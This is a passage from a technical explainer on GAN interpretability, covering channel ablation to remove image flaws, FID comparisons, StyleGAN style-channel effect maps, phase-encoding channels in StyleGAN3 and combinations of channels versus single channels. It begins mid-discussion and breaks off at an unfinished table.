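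This limits what a viewer can predict about the final image from a layer4 heatmap. Two cells with the same high values in all 20 door channels can produce a door in one image and plain sky in another, and those channels' heatmaps don't show which it will be. Predicting the door also requires the values of the other 492 channels in and around the cell.

Heatmaps predict where doors will appear more reliably in ordinary pictures than the insertions suggest. The first four layers compute the door channels and their surroundings together from the same random vector, so high door values in the middle of the sky should be rare unless a researcher puts them there. Measures such as IoU show how accurate the predictions are on normal output, but the insertions show that this accuracy also depends on the surroundings being normal.

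### Channels behind visible flaws

The same intervention can remove mistakes. Some of the bedroom generator's pictures contain obvious flaws, and Bau and colleagues looked for the channels that cause them. For each of the 512 channels in layer4, a person viewed the ten images from a sample of 1,000 that activated the channel most, and noted the channels whose images had the clearest flaws. Finding 20 such channels took about ten minutes.

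They measured the effect of ablating these with FID, the distance between two sets of pictures in a classifier's features. For each set, μ is the list of average features and Σ is a table of how much the features vary, singly and together. For the real set 1 and the generated set 2,

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. With only one feature, this would be the squared difference of the two averages plus the squared difference of the two standard deviations. If real pictures had an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and generated ones had 5 and 2, the FID would be 4 + 1 = 5. Identical statistics give 0.

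Bau and colleagues compared 50,000 real photographs with 10,000 generated pictures on which the faulty channels were highly active. Bau's thesis gives the full set of results:

| Channels set to zero | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 43.16 |
| 20 that a person picked | 27.14 |
| 20 that a program picked | 27.6 |
| Both lists together (30 channels) | 26.1 |
| 20 at random | 43.17 |

People saw the improvement too. In a survey with 20,000 answers, raters found the picture with the 20 hand-picked channels ablated more realistic than the original in 72.4% of judgements. When random channels were ablated instead, the figure was 49.9%, about what would be expected by chance.

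The pictures came from the part of the generator's output where the faulty channels are most active, so the drop for an average picture would probably be smaller than 16 points. This is still the most convincing of the experiments because it has a control, in which zeroing 20 random channels made no detectable difference to FID or to the raters' judgements. The control also lends some support to the tree experiment, since it suggests that zeroing 20 of a layer's 512 channels does little harm by itself.

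The program chose channels by the FID of each one's top-activating pictures, and its list included 10 of the 20 channels picked by hand. One hand-picked channel it missed had an FID of only 13.35, presumably because its flaw was too small or too rare to move the averages. The channel with the worst FID, 46.29, was on both lists.

Although only half of the channels overlap, the two lists work almost equally well. Perhaps the ten shared channels cause most of the flaws, or perhaps different channels contribute to the same flaws. The comparison also favours the program's list, because the program selected its channels using FID, which is also the measure used to evaluate the result.

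### Better ways to find them

Choosing channels by FID can pick out channels whose pictures have no flaws, because the top 10,000 pictures for a channel are a skewed sample. If a channel is associated with domes, all its top pictures have domes but most real churches don't, so the FID rises. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (Tousi, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) reports a channel of this sort in another church generator. It had the fifth-highest FID of 512 channels, but its pictures looked natural.

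Their method uses the location of flaws and amounts to dissection with "flaw" as the concept. They labelled 2,000 generated pictures by hand as normal or flawed and trained a classifier to tell normal, flawed and real pictures apart. They then used GradCAM, which marks the regions a classifier's decision depends on most, to outline the flaw in each flawed picture. A channel's "defective score" is the average IoU between these outlines and the channel's top-0.5% mask.

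Each flaw involved several channels. Ablating the 20 highest-scoring channels in one layer didn't repair a texture error on a church, because the 20 didn't include all the channels that caused it. Ablating 15 channels that the researchers had picked by hand repaired the error. Removing more channels can damage other parts of the image. In one picture, it shrank a stain in the corner but degraded the trees and the church next to it.

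Tousi and colleagues therefore turned channels down instead of off, and spread the correction over the first six layers. In each layer they took the 20% of channels with the highest defective scores and applied

new value = 0.9 × (1 − defective score) × old value

with the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A channel with a score of 0.5 keeps 45% of its value. They compared the methods on 1,000 flawed pictures from each of three Progressive GANs:

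| FID after changing | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random channels | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Channels with the worst FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Channels with the highest defective scores | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Channels turned down over six layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal pictures, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

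(FID depends on the number of pictures, and this table uses only 1,000 real ones, so its values aren't comparable with those of Bau and colleagues.)

Choosing channels by FID made the faces worse. Turning channels down over six layers worked best in every case, closing about 94% of the FID gap to normal pictures for churches, 64% for bedrooms and 23% for faces. Human raters relabelled 54.5% of the corrected churches as normal, 46.8% of the bedrooms and 53% of the faces. Nearly half of the churches therefore still looked flawed despite their excellent FID, and the faces improved far more in the human ratings than in FID.

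Removing random channels raised the FID by about six points in all three generators, whereas it made no difference in the earlier study. Tousi and colleagues generally worked with 20% of a layer, around 100 channels, which may explain the difference. If so, removing random channels is harmless for 20 channels but not for 100.

The corrections had side effects. Some faces lost their glasses along with the flaw in the background, one face turned to a different angle, and one church changed its structure. A channel associated with flaws evidently affects other features of the image as well.

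Both approaches rely on a classifier, labels or a large set of photographs from outside the generator. Jeong, Han and Choi (2021) tried to avoid this in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*. They noticed that the numbers behind a flawed region tend to be high only for a small range of random vectors, while those behind a well-drawn mouth stay high over a wide range.

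To measure this, they take one cell of one channel and vary one entry of the random vector at a time, in both directions, until the cell's value reaches zero or the entry has moved by 30. Then they compute the curvature of a parabola through the starting point and the two end points. If the value is 10 and falls to zero after 3 steps each way, the curvature is about −1.1; if it takes 30 steps, the curvature is about −0.011, a hundred times weaker. The cell's score is the average curvature over all the entries. Sharp dips below zero count as well as sharp peaks, so the method uses negative values that a mask would hide.

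Jeong and colleagues scored 10,000 pictures from each of seven generators. For every generator, the 1,000 pictures with the sharpest peaks and dips were less realistic than a random selection, on a measure that compares a picture's features with those of real photographs. The scoring works quite well for spotting bad pictures without outside help.

Correcting the flawed pictures was harder. Turning down the 100 channels with the highest average scores in each early layer raised the pictures' realism score in five generators, four of them StyleGAN2 models. But the score fell from 1.017 to 1.002 on Progressive GAN bedrooms and from 1.012 to 1.000 on churches, the two kinds of scene in which supervised selection of channels had worked best. Evidently, removing a channel with a suspicious pattern of activity does not always help.

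### Is zero really "off"?

In the DCGAN of 2015, the activation function σ turns every negative sum into zero, so an inactive channel has the value zero. The Progressive GAN keeps negative values, so switching off a channel by setting it to zero raises its value if it was at −2. If another channel normally varies between 4 and 8, zero is outside the range that the later layers received in training. The image may then change because the input is unusual, not because the channel's information is missing.

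Insertion has a similar problem. Each of the 20 door values is normal in a cell with a door, but it is not normal to combine them with the values of a cell full of sky. Dividing by the root mean square makes the combination even more unusual, because large inserted values weaken all the other channels in the cell. If all 512 channels have the value 1 and 20 of them are raised to 10, the root mean square rises from 1 to 2.2, and the other 492 reach the next layer at 45% of their former strength.

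The random controls partly answer this objection, because setting random channels to zero didn't make the pictures worse. But setting a particular channel to zero, such as one that is always high, could still damage the picture. Setting a channel to its average over the sample, or to its value in a similar picture without trees, would be a gentler test. Tousi and colleagues scaled values towards zero, usually without reaching it, to preserve more of the picture.

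### One channel or twenty?

The main results all concern sets of channels. Ablating 20 channels together removes half of the trees, but this doesn't show how much each channel contributes. One channel might account for nearly all of the effect and the other 19 for almost none. Or each channel might be dispensable on its own. If the later layers draw a tree whenever either channel A or channel B is high, ablating only one of them changes nothing, while ablating both removes the tree. A researcher who tested the channels one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

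Ablating a set of 20 channels therefore doesn't establish the project page's statement that channel 365 draws trees. The channel probably contributes, because its heatmap matches the trees and it belongs to an effective set. Measuring how much it contributes would require ablating it alone, and also ablating the other 19 while leaving it on. One reason for caution is that the kitchen generator often draws large windows while its window channel stays low.

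### The segmentation model as judge

For trees and doors, the same segmentation model helps choose the channels and then scores the result. If it mistakes hedges for trees, dissection picks out hedge channels, ablating them removes hedges, and the count of "tree" pixels falls as expected. The optimisation is more vulnerable to such errors than a ranking by IoU, because it searches directly for whatever changes the segmentation model's output. But it can exploit them only to a limited extent, because it adjusts just one value per channel and uses the same values for every picture.

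Ablated pictures may also be unlike anything the model saw in training. A tree that has faded to a greenish smudge could lose its label while a person can still see it. A falling pixel count for one object also doesn't measure what happens to the rest of the picture, since turning everything grey would remove 100% of the trees. Reporting the change for every other class as well as the target would solve this. For the church generator, the evidence available to readers is the published pictures and the statement that buildings stayed unchanged.

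The experiment on flawed bedrooms avoids the problem because a person chose the channels by looking at pictures, and neither FID nor the raters used the segmentation model.

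## Channel maps and effect maps in StyleGAN generators

A researcher who wants to strengthen or weaken a channel in a Progressive GAN has to overwrite its values partway through the computation. StyleGAN, the generator family that NVIDIA introduced in 2018, has a built-in setting for each channel that takes one value per image and strengthens or weakens the channel's whole feature map. So besides looking at where a channel is active, a researcher can change its setting slightly and record which pixels change. Those pixels form the channel's effect map, and they often lie outside the bright part of the heatmap.

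### One style value for each channel

The convolutions in a StyleGAN start from a learned 4×4 grid with 512 channels, which is the same for every image, rather than from the random vector z. A separate network turns z into w, another vector of 512 numbers. For each convolution, a learned linear function turns w into a list of style values. StyleGAN2 has one style value per channel.

Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, built the style values into the weights of the convolution. If s(u) is the style value of the incoming channel u, then for each outgoing channel v and offset d

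modulated weight(v, u, d) = s(u) × weight(v, u, d)

This is the same as multiplying channel u's feature map by s(u) in every cell. If the channel's values in three cells are 0, 2 and 8 and its style value is 3, the convolution receives 0, 6 and 24. The style value can't move activity from one cell to another.

A style value can amplify a feature map tenfold or more, which would upset the layers that follow. StyleGAN2 therefore rescales the weights of each outgoing channel, a step called demodulation:

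final weight(v, u, d) = modulated weight(v, u, d) / √( sum of all squared modulated weights of v + a tiny constant )

Demodulation slightly changes what the other channels contribute. Suppose 512 incoming channels have equal weights and a style value of 1, and a researcher raises one style value to 10. The sum of squares grows by a factor of 611/512, so the other 511 channels contribute about 8% less in every cell, including those where the raised channel is zero.

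As in a Progressive GAN, the stored values differ from what the next convolution receives, but in StyleGAN this is because they haven't yet been multiplied by the style value. A stored value of 10 with a style value of 0.5 reaches the convolution as 5, and a stored value of 2 with a style value of 5 reaches it as 10. The order of two pictures in a strip of top-activating images could therefore depend on whether they are ranked by values from before or after this multiplication.

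### A bright spot in every feature map

The original StyleGAN used a different kind of rescaling, and its feature maps helped show what was wrong with it. Many people had noticed blobs resembling water droplets in its images. Karras and colleagues found that the droplet is obvious in the feature maps even when it is hard to see in the finished image. It starts to form at a resolution of about 64×64, appears in all the feature maps from there on, and grows stronger at higher resolutions. This was puzzling because a discriminator should easily learn to detect such a regular flaw.

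They traced the droplet to an operation called adaptive instance normalisation, which treats each feature map separately:

new value = scale × (value − mean of the map) / (standard deviation of the map) + shift

The scale and the shift come from w. Dividing each feature map by its standard deviation erases any information in how strong one map is relative to another. Karras and colleagues hypothesise that the generator avoids this loss by creating a spike. If the ordinary values in a 64×64 map have a standard deviation of 1 and one of its 4,096 cells has the value 100, the standard deviation of the whole map rises to about 1.86, and the division shrinks the ordinary values to 54% of their size. A spike of 200 shrinks them to 30%. The generator can therefore control the strength of the signal in the rest of the map by setting the height of one small spot.

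The droplets disappeared when the researchers removed the normalisation, which shows that the droplets depend on it but not that they are useful to the generator. The rare images without a droplet, perhaps one in a thousand, are better evidence of its usefulness because they are badly corrupted. In one example from the paper, the droplet fails to form at 128×128, the facial features come out too strong, and several stray droplets appear in later layers.

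Demodulation calculates the scaling from the weights and style values, based on typical feature maps rather than measurements of the actual ones, so a spike no longer changes the scaling. The droplets vanished from both the images and the feature maps, while FID on faces barely changed, from 4.40 to 4.39. The researchers also found that they could drop the shift, so a StyleGAN2 channel has only one style value.

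In *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, Tan, Wen and Yang (2021) traced the droplet through the layers of the original generator. In the 128×128 feature maps, the values at the droplet were about ten times as large as those on the face. StyleGAN adds random noise to its feature maps. When they ran the generator again with the same z but different noise, the droplet moved and the face stayed almost unchanged.

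They also switched off single channels. In an 8×8 layer, switching off the channel with the highest value at the droplet moved the droplet without removing it, and switching off the next one moved it again. In a 128×128 layer, switching off channels one at a time changed only the droplet's colour or texture, and the droplet stayed in place even with all but one of the layer's channels off. By that layer, the droplet shows up in every channel and no single channel determines its position.

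Tan and colleagues think that droplets begin as chance peaks in the noise, which normalisation then amplifies. If a share α of the cells is much stronger than the rest, normalisation gives those cells an average value of about √((1 − α)/α), which is 1.5 for a face that fills 30% of the map and 10 for a spot that fills 1%. But noise can't be essential, because the generator they used for the ablations was trained without noise inputs and still produced droplets. Their account explains how a small spot grows, and the corrupted pictures suggest that the generator comes to depend on it.

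The droplet would interfere with dissection by taking up part of the mask of each channel where it is positive, so channels for hair and for teeth would share a bright patch in the background. Someone who looked at only one channel might mistake the patch for a response to something in the scene. The patch is obviously an artefact only when many channels are shown side by side.

### Active here, effective there

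The difference between the two maps is easiest to see in a picture of five pixels in a row. Suppose a single convolution turns two channels, A and B, into the picture. It multiplies A's value in the cell to the left of each pixel by 0.5, multiplies B's value in the pixel's own cell by 0.01, and adds the results. Both style values are 1, and demodulation is left out. The effect map is then the change in each pixel per unit of change in the style value:

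| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: feature map | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A: effect map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B: feature map | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B: effect map | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Channel A is active at pixel 3 and changes pixel 4. Channel B is active everywhere and changes almost nothing. Scaling each effect map to its own maximum would make B's map look as bright as A's, although A's effect is a hundred times as strong.

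Real generators have many convolutions after the channel, and each can shift or suppress the channel's signal. He, Henderson and Pugeault (2025), in *Generative Fields*, calculated how far one cell's influence can spread in a StyleGAN2 that makes 256×256-pixel images. A cell in an 8×8 feature map can affect at most a square of 251×251 pixels, nearly the whole image. The limit is 59×59 pixels for a 32×32 map and 11×11 for a 128×128 map. An early channel's heatmap therefore barely limits where its effect can appear, while a late channel's effect must stay close to where the channel is active.

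Some methods use a channel's activity as a stand-in for its effect. *StyleFusion* (Kafri, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) describes a score from earlier work, which is the share of a channel's summed squared values that falls inside a region such as the hair. The paper takes a score of 1 to mean that the channel's influence lies wholly within the region. But the formula uses only the feature map, so channel A would score 1 for pixel 3, which it doesn't change at all. The shortcut is more reasonable for late layers, and it takes little computation because it doesn't require calculating how the picture responds.

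### Finding channels with a local effect

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) measured the effect directly in *StyleSpace Analysis*. They call the full list of style values StyleSpace. A StyleGAN2 that generates 1024×1024-pixel images has 9,088 style values, of which 6,048 scale feature maps inside the main convolutions and 3,040 belong to small layers that convert feature maps to colours.

They start with a generated picture and its style values. For each style value, they compute the gradient of the picture, meaning how much each part of the picture would change if that value changed slightly. They do this at a reduced resolution of 32×32, so each effect map has 1,024 cells. A segmentation model labels the picture, and each cell takes the label that covers most of that cell.

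To compare channel u with a region c, such as the mouth, they choose a threshold that makes the effect mask exactly as large as the region. If the mouth covers 20 cells, the mask is the 20 cells where the effect is strongest. The score is

overlap(u, c) = (cells in both the mask and c) / (cells in c)²

The square gives extra weight to small regions. Wu and colleagues chose it because it worked well. With the square, a randomly placed mask would score 1/1,024 on average for a region of any size, so multiplying a score by 1,024 gives its ratio to the score expected by chance.

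Small regions can reach much higher scores. For example, hair might cover 200 cells and the mouth 20. A channel with 150 of its 200 strongest cells on the hair scores 3.8 times chance for hair. If 2 of its 20 strongest cells lie on the mouth, it scores 5.1 times chance for the mouth, so the mouth ranks above hair.

A requirement of consistency guards against accidents of this sort. Wu and colleagues repeat the comparison for 1,000 pictures and record the winning region in each. They call a channel locally active if the same region wins in most of the pictures and the runner-up wins at most half as often. The results for three generators were:

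| | Faces | Cars | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-map channels | 6,048 | 5,952 | 5,376 |
| Locally active | 1,871 (30.9%) | 913 (15.3%) | 421 (7.8%) |
| Most common regions | clothes 34.9%, hair 21% | windows 33.1%, wheels 27.3% | bed 27.6% |

For cars, that makes about 302 channels for windows and 249 for wheels. Most locally active channels are in the middle layers, with hardly any in the earliest or latest. Clothes and hair are large regions, so the bonus for small regions evidently wasn't the only factor in the results. The three percentages in the second row are hard to compare because the generators differ in resolution and the segmentation models divide the scenes differently.

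None of the 3,040 style values in the colour layers had a local effect. Changing them altered the colours of the central object or the whole picture, but did not alter any shapes.

The threshold in this test always produces a mask as large as the region, however weak the effect. Channel B's effect map would go through the same steps as A's. "Locally active" therefore describes where a channel's effect is concentrated, and such a channel may make no visible difference.

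### How many of these channels do something recognisable?

For the face generator, Wu and colleagues took the channels with the highest overlap in each of nine regions, changed their style values, and judged for themselves whether the result was meaningful:

| Region | Meaningful among ranks 1–5 | Ranks 6–10 | Ranks 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyebrows | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Background | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hair | 5 | 4 | 8 |
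| Nose | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Mouth | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Clothes | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Eyes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ears | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Neck | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| All nine | 37 of 45 (82%) | 25 of 45 (56%) | 41 of 90 (46%) |

The share falls as more channels are included, from 69% for the top ten to 57% for the top 20. For the eyes, only one of the channels ranked 11th to 20th had an effect the researchers could recognise. They tested at most 180 of the 1,871 channels, and the trend suggests a lower share among the rest. The judgements are subjective, as the paper acknowledges, and some channels counted separately control similar things, such as lip size.

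Four channels for the ear each have a specific effect. Some change whether the ear is visible, and others change its shape or whether it has an earring. All four might have much the same effect map, so the map only narrows down where to look, and the reader has to see the changed pictures to tell what each channel does.

Wu and colleagues also started from an attribute and searched for its channels. They collected 1,000 generated portraits with an attribute such as grey hair and measured how many standard deviations each style value lay from its usual average. A channel's relevance is the size of its average deviation across these portraits divided by the spread of those deviations. If a channel's style value averages 2 standard deviations above normal in grey-haired portraits, with a spread of 0.5, the channel's relevance is 4.

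They ranked the channels for 26 attributes and examined the top 30 for each. For 16 attributes, at least one channel controlled the attribute by itself, and for 14 of these, the highest-ranked channel did so. Grey hair and black hair each had one such channel. No single channel controlled any of the remaining ten attributes, which included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones".

The effect maps also helped here by limiting the search to channels that were locally active in the right region. With this limit and only 20 example portraits, the top five channels included a correct one more than 92% of the time.

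Whether one channel can control an attribute depends partly on how broadly the attribute is defined. Yan, Zhao and Shen (2023), in *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels*, found a channel that changes skin wrinkles and listed it under "young", which had no single channel in the earlier study. They add that youth also shows in the hair and eyebrows, which this channel does not change. In their tests, one channel could control lipstick, but eyeglasses needed several.

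Yan and colleagues also measured how a region's total effect is spread over the channels. For the mouth, the top 200 of the 9,088 style channels account for 40.6% of the gradient strength, about 30 times as much per channel as the rest. The other 8,888 channels account for 59.4%, so a researcher who looked only at the top 200 would miss more than half of the total effect on the mouth.

Their measure probably misses some channels because it averages the gradient over the region before taking its size, so increases and decreases cancel. For example, a channel that shifts the edge of the lips would score zero if it brightened 50 pixels and darkened 50 others by the same amount.

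### Recent uses

Researchers still use style channels in this way, mostly as a tool for other work. *Generative Fields* reports that edits to a face's pose and expression depend on few style channels. He et al. transferred the pose and expression of ten photographs to one generated face and listed the 50 most heavily used style channels each time. The ten lists contained only 94 different channels out of 4,928, whereas ten random lists would have contained about 478.

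To test whether reach matters, they also limited the edits to the first three convolutions, whose cells can affect more than the width of a face. The pose was more accurate than with the first eight convolutions, but the expression was much less accurate. *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (2026) finds a similar division in a StyleGAN with 16 layers of style input. Information about geometry and lighting is concentrated in layers 0 to 5, gloss in layer 6, painting style in layer 8, and colour from layer 9 onwards.

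*Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) applies Wu and colleagues' relevance score to a StyleGAN2 trained on monkey faces. The researchers looked for channels that respond to an open mouth across several expressions, such as a yawn and a scream, and did the same for closed eyes. The average of the top five channels for each movement varied with the expression in much the same way across 20 monkeys. Because the result is an average, it doesn't show how well any single channel would have tracked the movement.

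Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, use single style channels to look for weaknesses in image classifiers. Their program changes one channel at a time and checks whether this lowers the confidence of, for example, an eyeglasses detector. It then gives a vision-language model the original picture, the changed picture and a mask of their difference, and has it judge whether the change involves the glasses. The program repeats this for several pictures per channel and takes the majority answer.

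That mask is an effect map for a large change in the style value, whereas a gradient predicts only the effect of a small one. If a pair of glasses appears only once the value passes some level, the gradient below that level may be close to zero around the eyes. Large changes take longer to test. Trying all 9,088 channels in turn took about 140 seconds, while ranking them by gradient took 5.5 seconds.

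Chen and colleagues note that style values are not perfectly separate controls. If a channel adds glasses and also slightly alters the eyebrows, they count it as a glasses channel and ignore the eyebrows. This is sensible for testing a classifier, but the resulting labels leave out side effects.

### Feature maps that carry waves

StyleGAN3 produces pictures about as realistic as those of StyleGAN2, but some of its feature maps work differently. In *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) wanted to fix a fault in how StyleGAN2 pictures change gradually, as in a video. When a head turns, the fur or hair tends to stay at the same pixels instead of moving with the surface. The generator got information about absolute position from the borders of its grids, from the noise inputs and from imperfect filtering when it enlarged the feature maps.

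The researchers removed these clues by treating each feature map as samples of a smooth, continuous signal and redesigning every step so that shifting the signal shifts the picture by the same amount. On a dataset of unaligned faces, FID hardly changed (3.79 for StyleGAN2 and 3.67 for the new version), but detail now moved with the surface.

StyleGAN3's grids extend ten cells beyond the picture on every side to keep their borders out of it, so a program has to cut off this margin before drawing a heatmap. For example, a layer with 16×16 cells over the picture has a stored feature map of 36×36. If a program stretched the whole map over a picture of 256×256 pixels, it would draw the cell at the picture's left edge about 75 pixels in, instead of 8.

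Karras and colleagues show examples in which all of StyleGAN2's feature maps seem to encode the magnitude of a signal, while some of StyleGAN3's encode its phase, the position within a repeating wave. They think the generator needs phase information to place detail on a surface, because the waves give it coordinates that move with the object. The paper doesn't report how many channels encode phase.

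A thresholded mask represents such a channel poorly. Suppose the channel contains a wave that oscillates between 1 and −1 across a face and is zero elsewhere. At a threshold of 0.5, the mask is a set of stripes covering a third of the face. Its IoU with "face" is therefore one third, even though the wave fills the face exactly, and no positive threshold can raise it above one half. If the wave shifts by half a cycle, the stripes move to parts of the face that the mask previously excluded. A viewer might conclude that the channel had switched to different parts of the face, when only the wave's phase had changed.

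The value in a single cell is ambiguous too, since 0.5 could be the crest of a weak wave or a point on the slope of a strong one. A second channel with the same wave a quarter of a cycle behind would distinguish the two cases, because the height of the wave is the square root of the sum of the two squared values. Karras and colleagues' figure shows three feature maps at once, as the red, green and blue of one image, which makes such patterns visible where a single heatmap would show only stripes.

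An effect map only partly solves this problem. A style value multiplies the whole feature map by one number, so changing it makes the wave taller or flatter. This alters the crests and troughs but not the points where the wave crosses zero, so the effect map may also be striped unless later layers smooth it out. Sliding the wave along the surface would show whether the channel sets the position of the detail, but changing the style value can't do this.

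## Single channels compared with combinations of channels

In StyleGAN3, the height of a wave can depend on two channels together, and neither channel's heatmap shows it. Trees or sofas might likewise correspond to a weighted combination of many channels, called a direction. Multiplying each channel's map by its weight and adding the results gives a feature map for the direction. Researchers can therefore compute masks and scores for directions in the same way as for channels and see which match objects better.

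### Rotating the channels

*Network Dissection* compares single channels with combinations of channels in AlexNet, an early image classifier, in this case trained to recognise types of scene. The researchers used a mathematical rotation to replace the 256 channels of its fifth convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those channels.

Two channels are enough to see what a rotation does. Suppose one channel has the value 10 on trees and 0 on grass, and another has 0 on trees and 10 on grass. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives

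new channel 1 = 0.71 × tree channel + 0.71 × grass channel

new channel 2 = 0.71 × grass channel − 0.71 × tree channel

On trees, the new channels have the values 7.1 and −7.1, and on grass they both have the value 7.1. The reverse rotation restores the original values, so no information is lost. But the mask of new channel 1 covers both trees and grass. If trees and grass fill equal areas, its IoU with "tree" is 0.5, whereas the original tree channel scored 1. In the real test, each new channel mixes all 256 old ones, with weights of magnitude about 1/16.

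The rotated channels matched far fewer concepts than the learned ones. In a dense distributed code, where most directions match some concept, they would be expected to match about as many. In the example from Bau's thesis, 72 concepts match at least one learned channel with an IoU above 0.04, but only 18 match a rotated one. Objects fall from 32 to 5, while textures fall only from 25 to 10. The original paper puts the overall drop at 80%, slightly more than these counts imply. The number of matches decreased as the rotation increased.

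The rotated values are about as useful for classification. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the researchers froze the convolutional layers, then reset and retrained the later layers. Accuracy reached 51.7% with rotated values and 51.9% without rotation. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and both lost many of their matches.

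This is strong evidence against a dense distributed code, but much weaker evidence that channels are the best directions to look at. If "tree" corresponded to one particular mixture of 20 channels, a random rotation would almost certainly miss it.

Looking only at top-activating images could have hidden the difference between learned and rotated channels, as looking only at top-activating sentences may have done in the study of BERT. For heads, the top images of a rotated channel looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best learned channel.

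All these tests used classifiers, but a generator could easily be tested in the same way, by rotating r, scoring the rotated feature maps, and reversing the rotation before running f so that the pictures stay the same. There is some reason to expect a similar result, because only the function σ treats each channel separately in a Progressive GAN. A convolution can absorb a rotation into its weights, enlarging the grid treats all channels alike, and the root mean square of a cell is the same before and after a rotation. But σ shrinks negative sums here instead of setting them to zero as it does in AlexNet, so it may tie concepts to single channels less strongly.

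A network's design can greatly affect how many concepts match single channels. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, to AlexNet greatly reduced the number of matching concepts, while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. The researchers suspect that this rescaling makes it easy for training to rotate the channels. In the Progressive GAN, however, dividing the values in each cell by their root mean square was associated with more matches, so the number of matches in one architecture doesn't reliably predict the number in another.

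### Many channels for one object

In a generator, several channels usually match the same kind of object. The 65 sofa channels in the living-room generator make up 13% of their layer. In layer3 of the dining-room generator, Bau and colleagues found that 31 of the 512 channels match tables or parts of tables.

The sofa channels might be near copies of one another, or each might have high values on different sofas or different parts of a sofa. Adding up their feature maps would help distinguish these cases, because the sum would fit the sofas much better than a single map only if the channels were complementary. In either case, calling one of the 65 "the sofa channel" would be misleading, even if its mask always lies on sofas.

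A viewer who looks only at the kitchen generator's window channel, number 314, can miss some windows. The channel's peak value predicted large windows with 78.2% accuracy. If every error were a missed window, the channel would miss 349 of the 800 pictures with large windows, or 43.6%. Some errors are probably false alarms, but Bau and colleagues suggest that other channels could be producing the windows this one misses.

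If three such channels each missed 43.6% of the windows independently, all three would miss the same window only 8.3% of the time. Real channels in one layer are unlikely to be independent, but a combination could still do much better than its best single channel.

### Fitting the best combination

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much a combination gains, again using AlexNet but in a version that had learned to recognise objects. They first gave every channel the usual mask of its top 0.5% of values. For each concept, they then learned one weight per channel from labelled photographs. A cell belongs to the predicted region if

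w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … > 0

where m is 1 for a channel whose mask covers the cell and 0 for the others. Choosing a single channel amounts to giving it a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0.

Channel 66 in the fifth layer is active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it can't be used alone to distinguish them. In an invented example, the combination for "sheep" gives this channel a weight of 1.0, a wool channel 0.8 and a mane channel −1.5. A woolly torso then scores 1.8 and counts as a sheep, while a torso with a mane scores −0.5 and doesn't. The mane channel improves the sheep mask although it is never active on sheep, so sheep heatmaps would not show its usefulness.

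On new photographs, the combination outlined the concept at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7% of concepts in the fifth layer and 91.6% in the first. In the fifth layer, it was at least as good at detecting whether the concept was present for 88.1% of concepts. The combinations that did worse than a single channel mostly had very few training examples or, in the outlining task, objects that covered less than 1% of the picture. Of the 133 that did worse at detecting presence, 103 had at most 20 training photographs of the concept.

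Fong and Vedaldi also limited how many channels a combination could use. For outlining, results were best with 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Colours are spread over half of the channels in this layer, even though they are among the easiest things for a viewer to name. The 16 channels for objects are close to the 20 that Bau and colleagues used to remove trees, though Bau and colleagues chose that number themselves and were working with a generator. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still uses the best single channel, the best 16 and all channels as baselines for newer methods.

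The best single channel often has no mask on a picture that contains the concept, because none of its values reaches the threshold. Fong and Vedaldi therefore displayed examples from every tenth of the range of scores, instead of only the best ones. For "dog" and "airplane", the combination's masks were informative on most of these pictures, including low-scoring ones, while the single channel's masks made sense only on pictures with scores near the top of the range.

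Scores for single channels help identify which channels to combine. For 82% of concepts in the fifth layer, channels with a higher IoU tended to have higher weights, after any negative weights were set to zero. Ranking channels by IoU is a reasonable first guess at which ones matter, but it does not identify channels that help by ruling a concept out.

### Reading objects from a generator's feature maps

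Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, fitted similar combinations to generators. They enlarge all the feature maps, from every layer except the last, to the size of the picture. Each pixel then has one long list of channel values. For each class c, such as hair or nose, they learn a list of weights and compute

score of c at a pixel = sum over all channels of weight(c, channel) × value at the pixel

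Each pixel gets the class with the highest score. The weights come from 51,200 generated pictures that a segmentation model had labelled, and the test used another 10,000.

A weighted sum of channels has a heatmap in the same sense as a single channel. Enlarging a grid only multiplies values by fixed fractions and adds them, so the result is the same whether the channels are combined before or after enlarging. Suppose two neighbouring cells have the values 10 and 2 in one channel and 0 and 4 in another. Subtracting the second channel from the first gives 10 and −2, and the value halfway between them is 4. Enlarging first gives halfway values of 6 and 2, which also differ by 4.

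To find out whether something more complicated than a weighted sum would do better, Xu and Zheng also trained small neural networks on the same feature maps. In each cell of the table, the mean IoU over all classes for the weighted sum comes first, followed by that of the better network:

| | Faces | Bedrooms | Churches |
|---|---|---|---|
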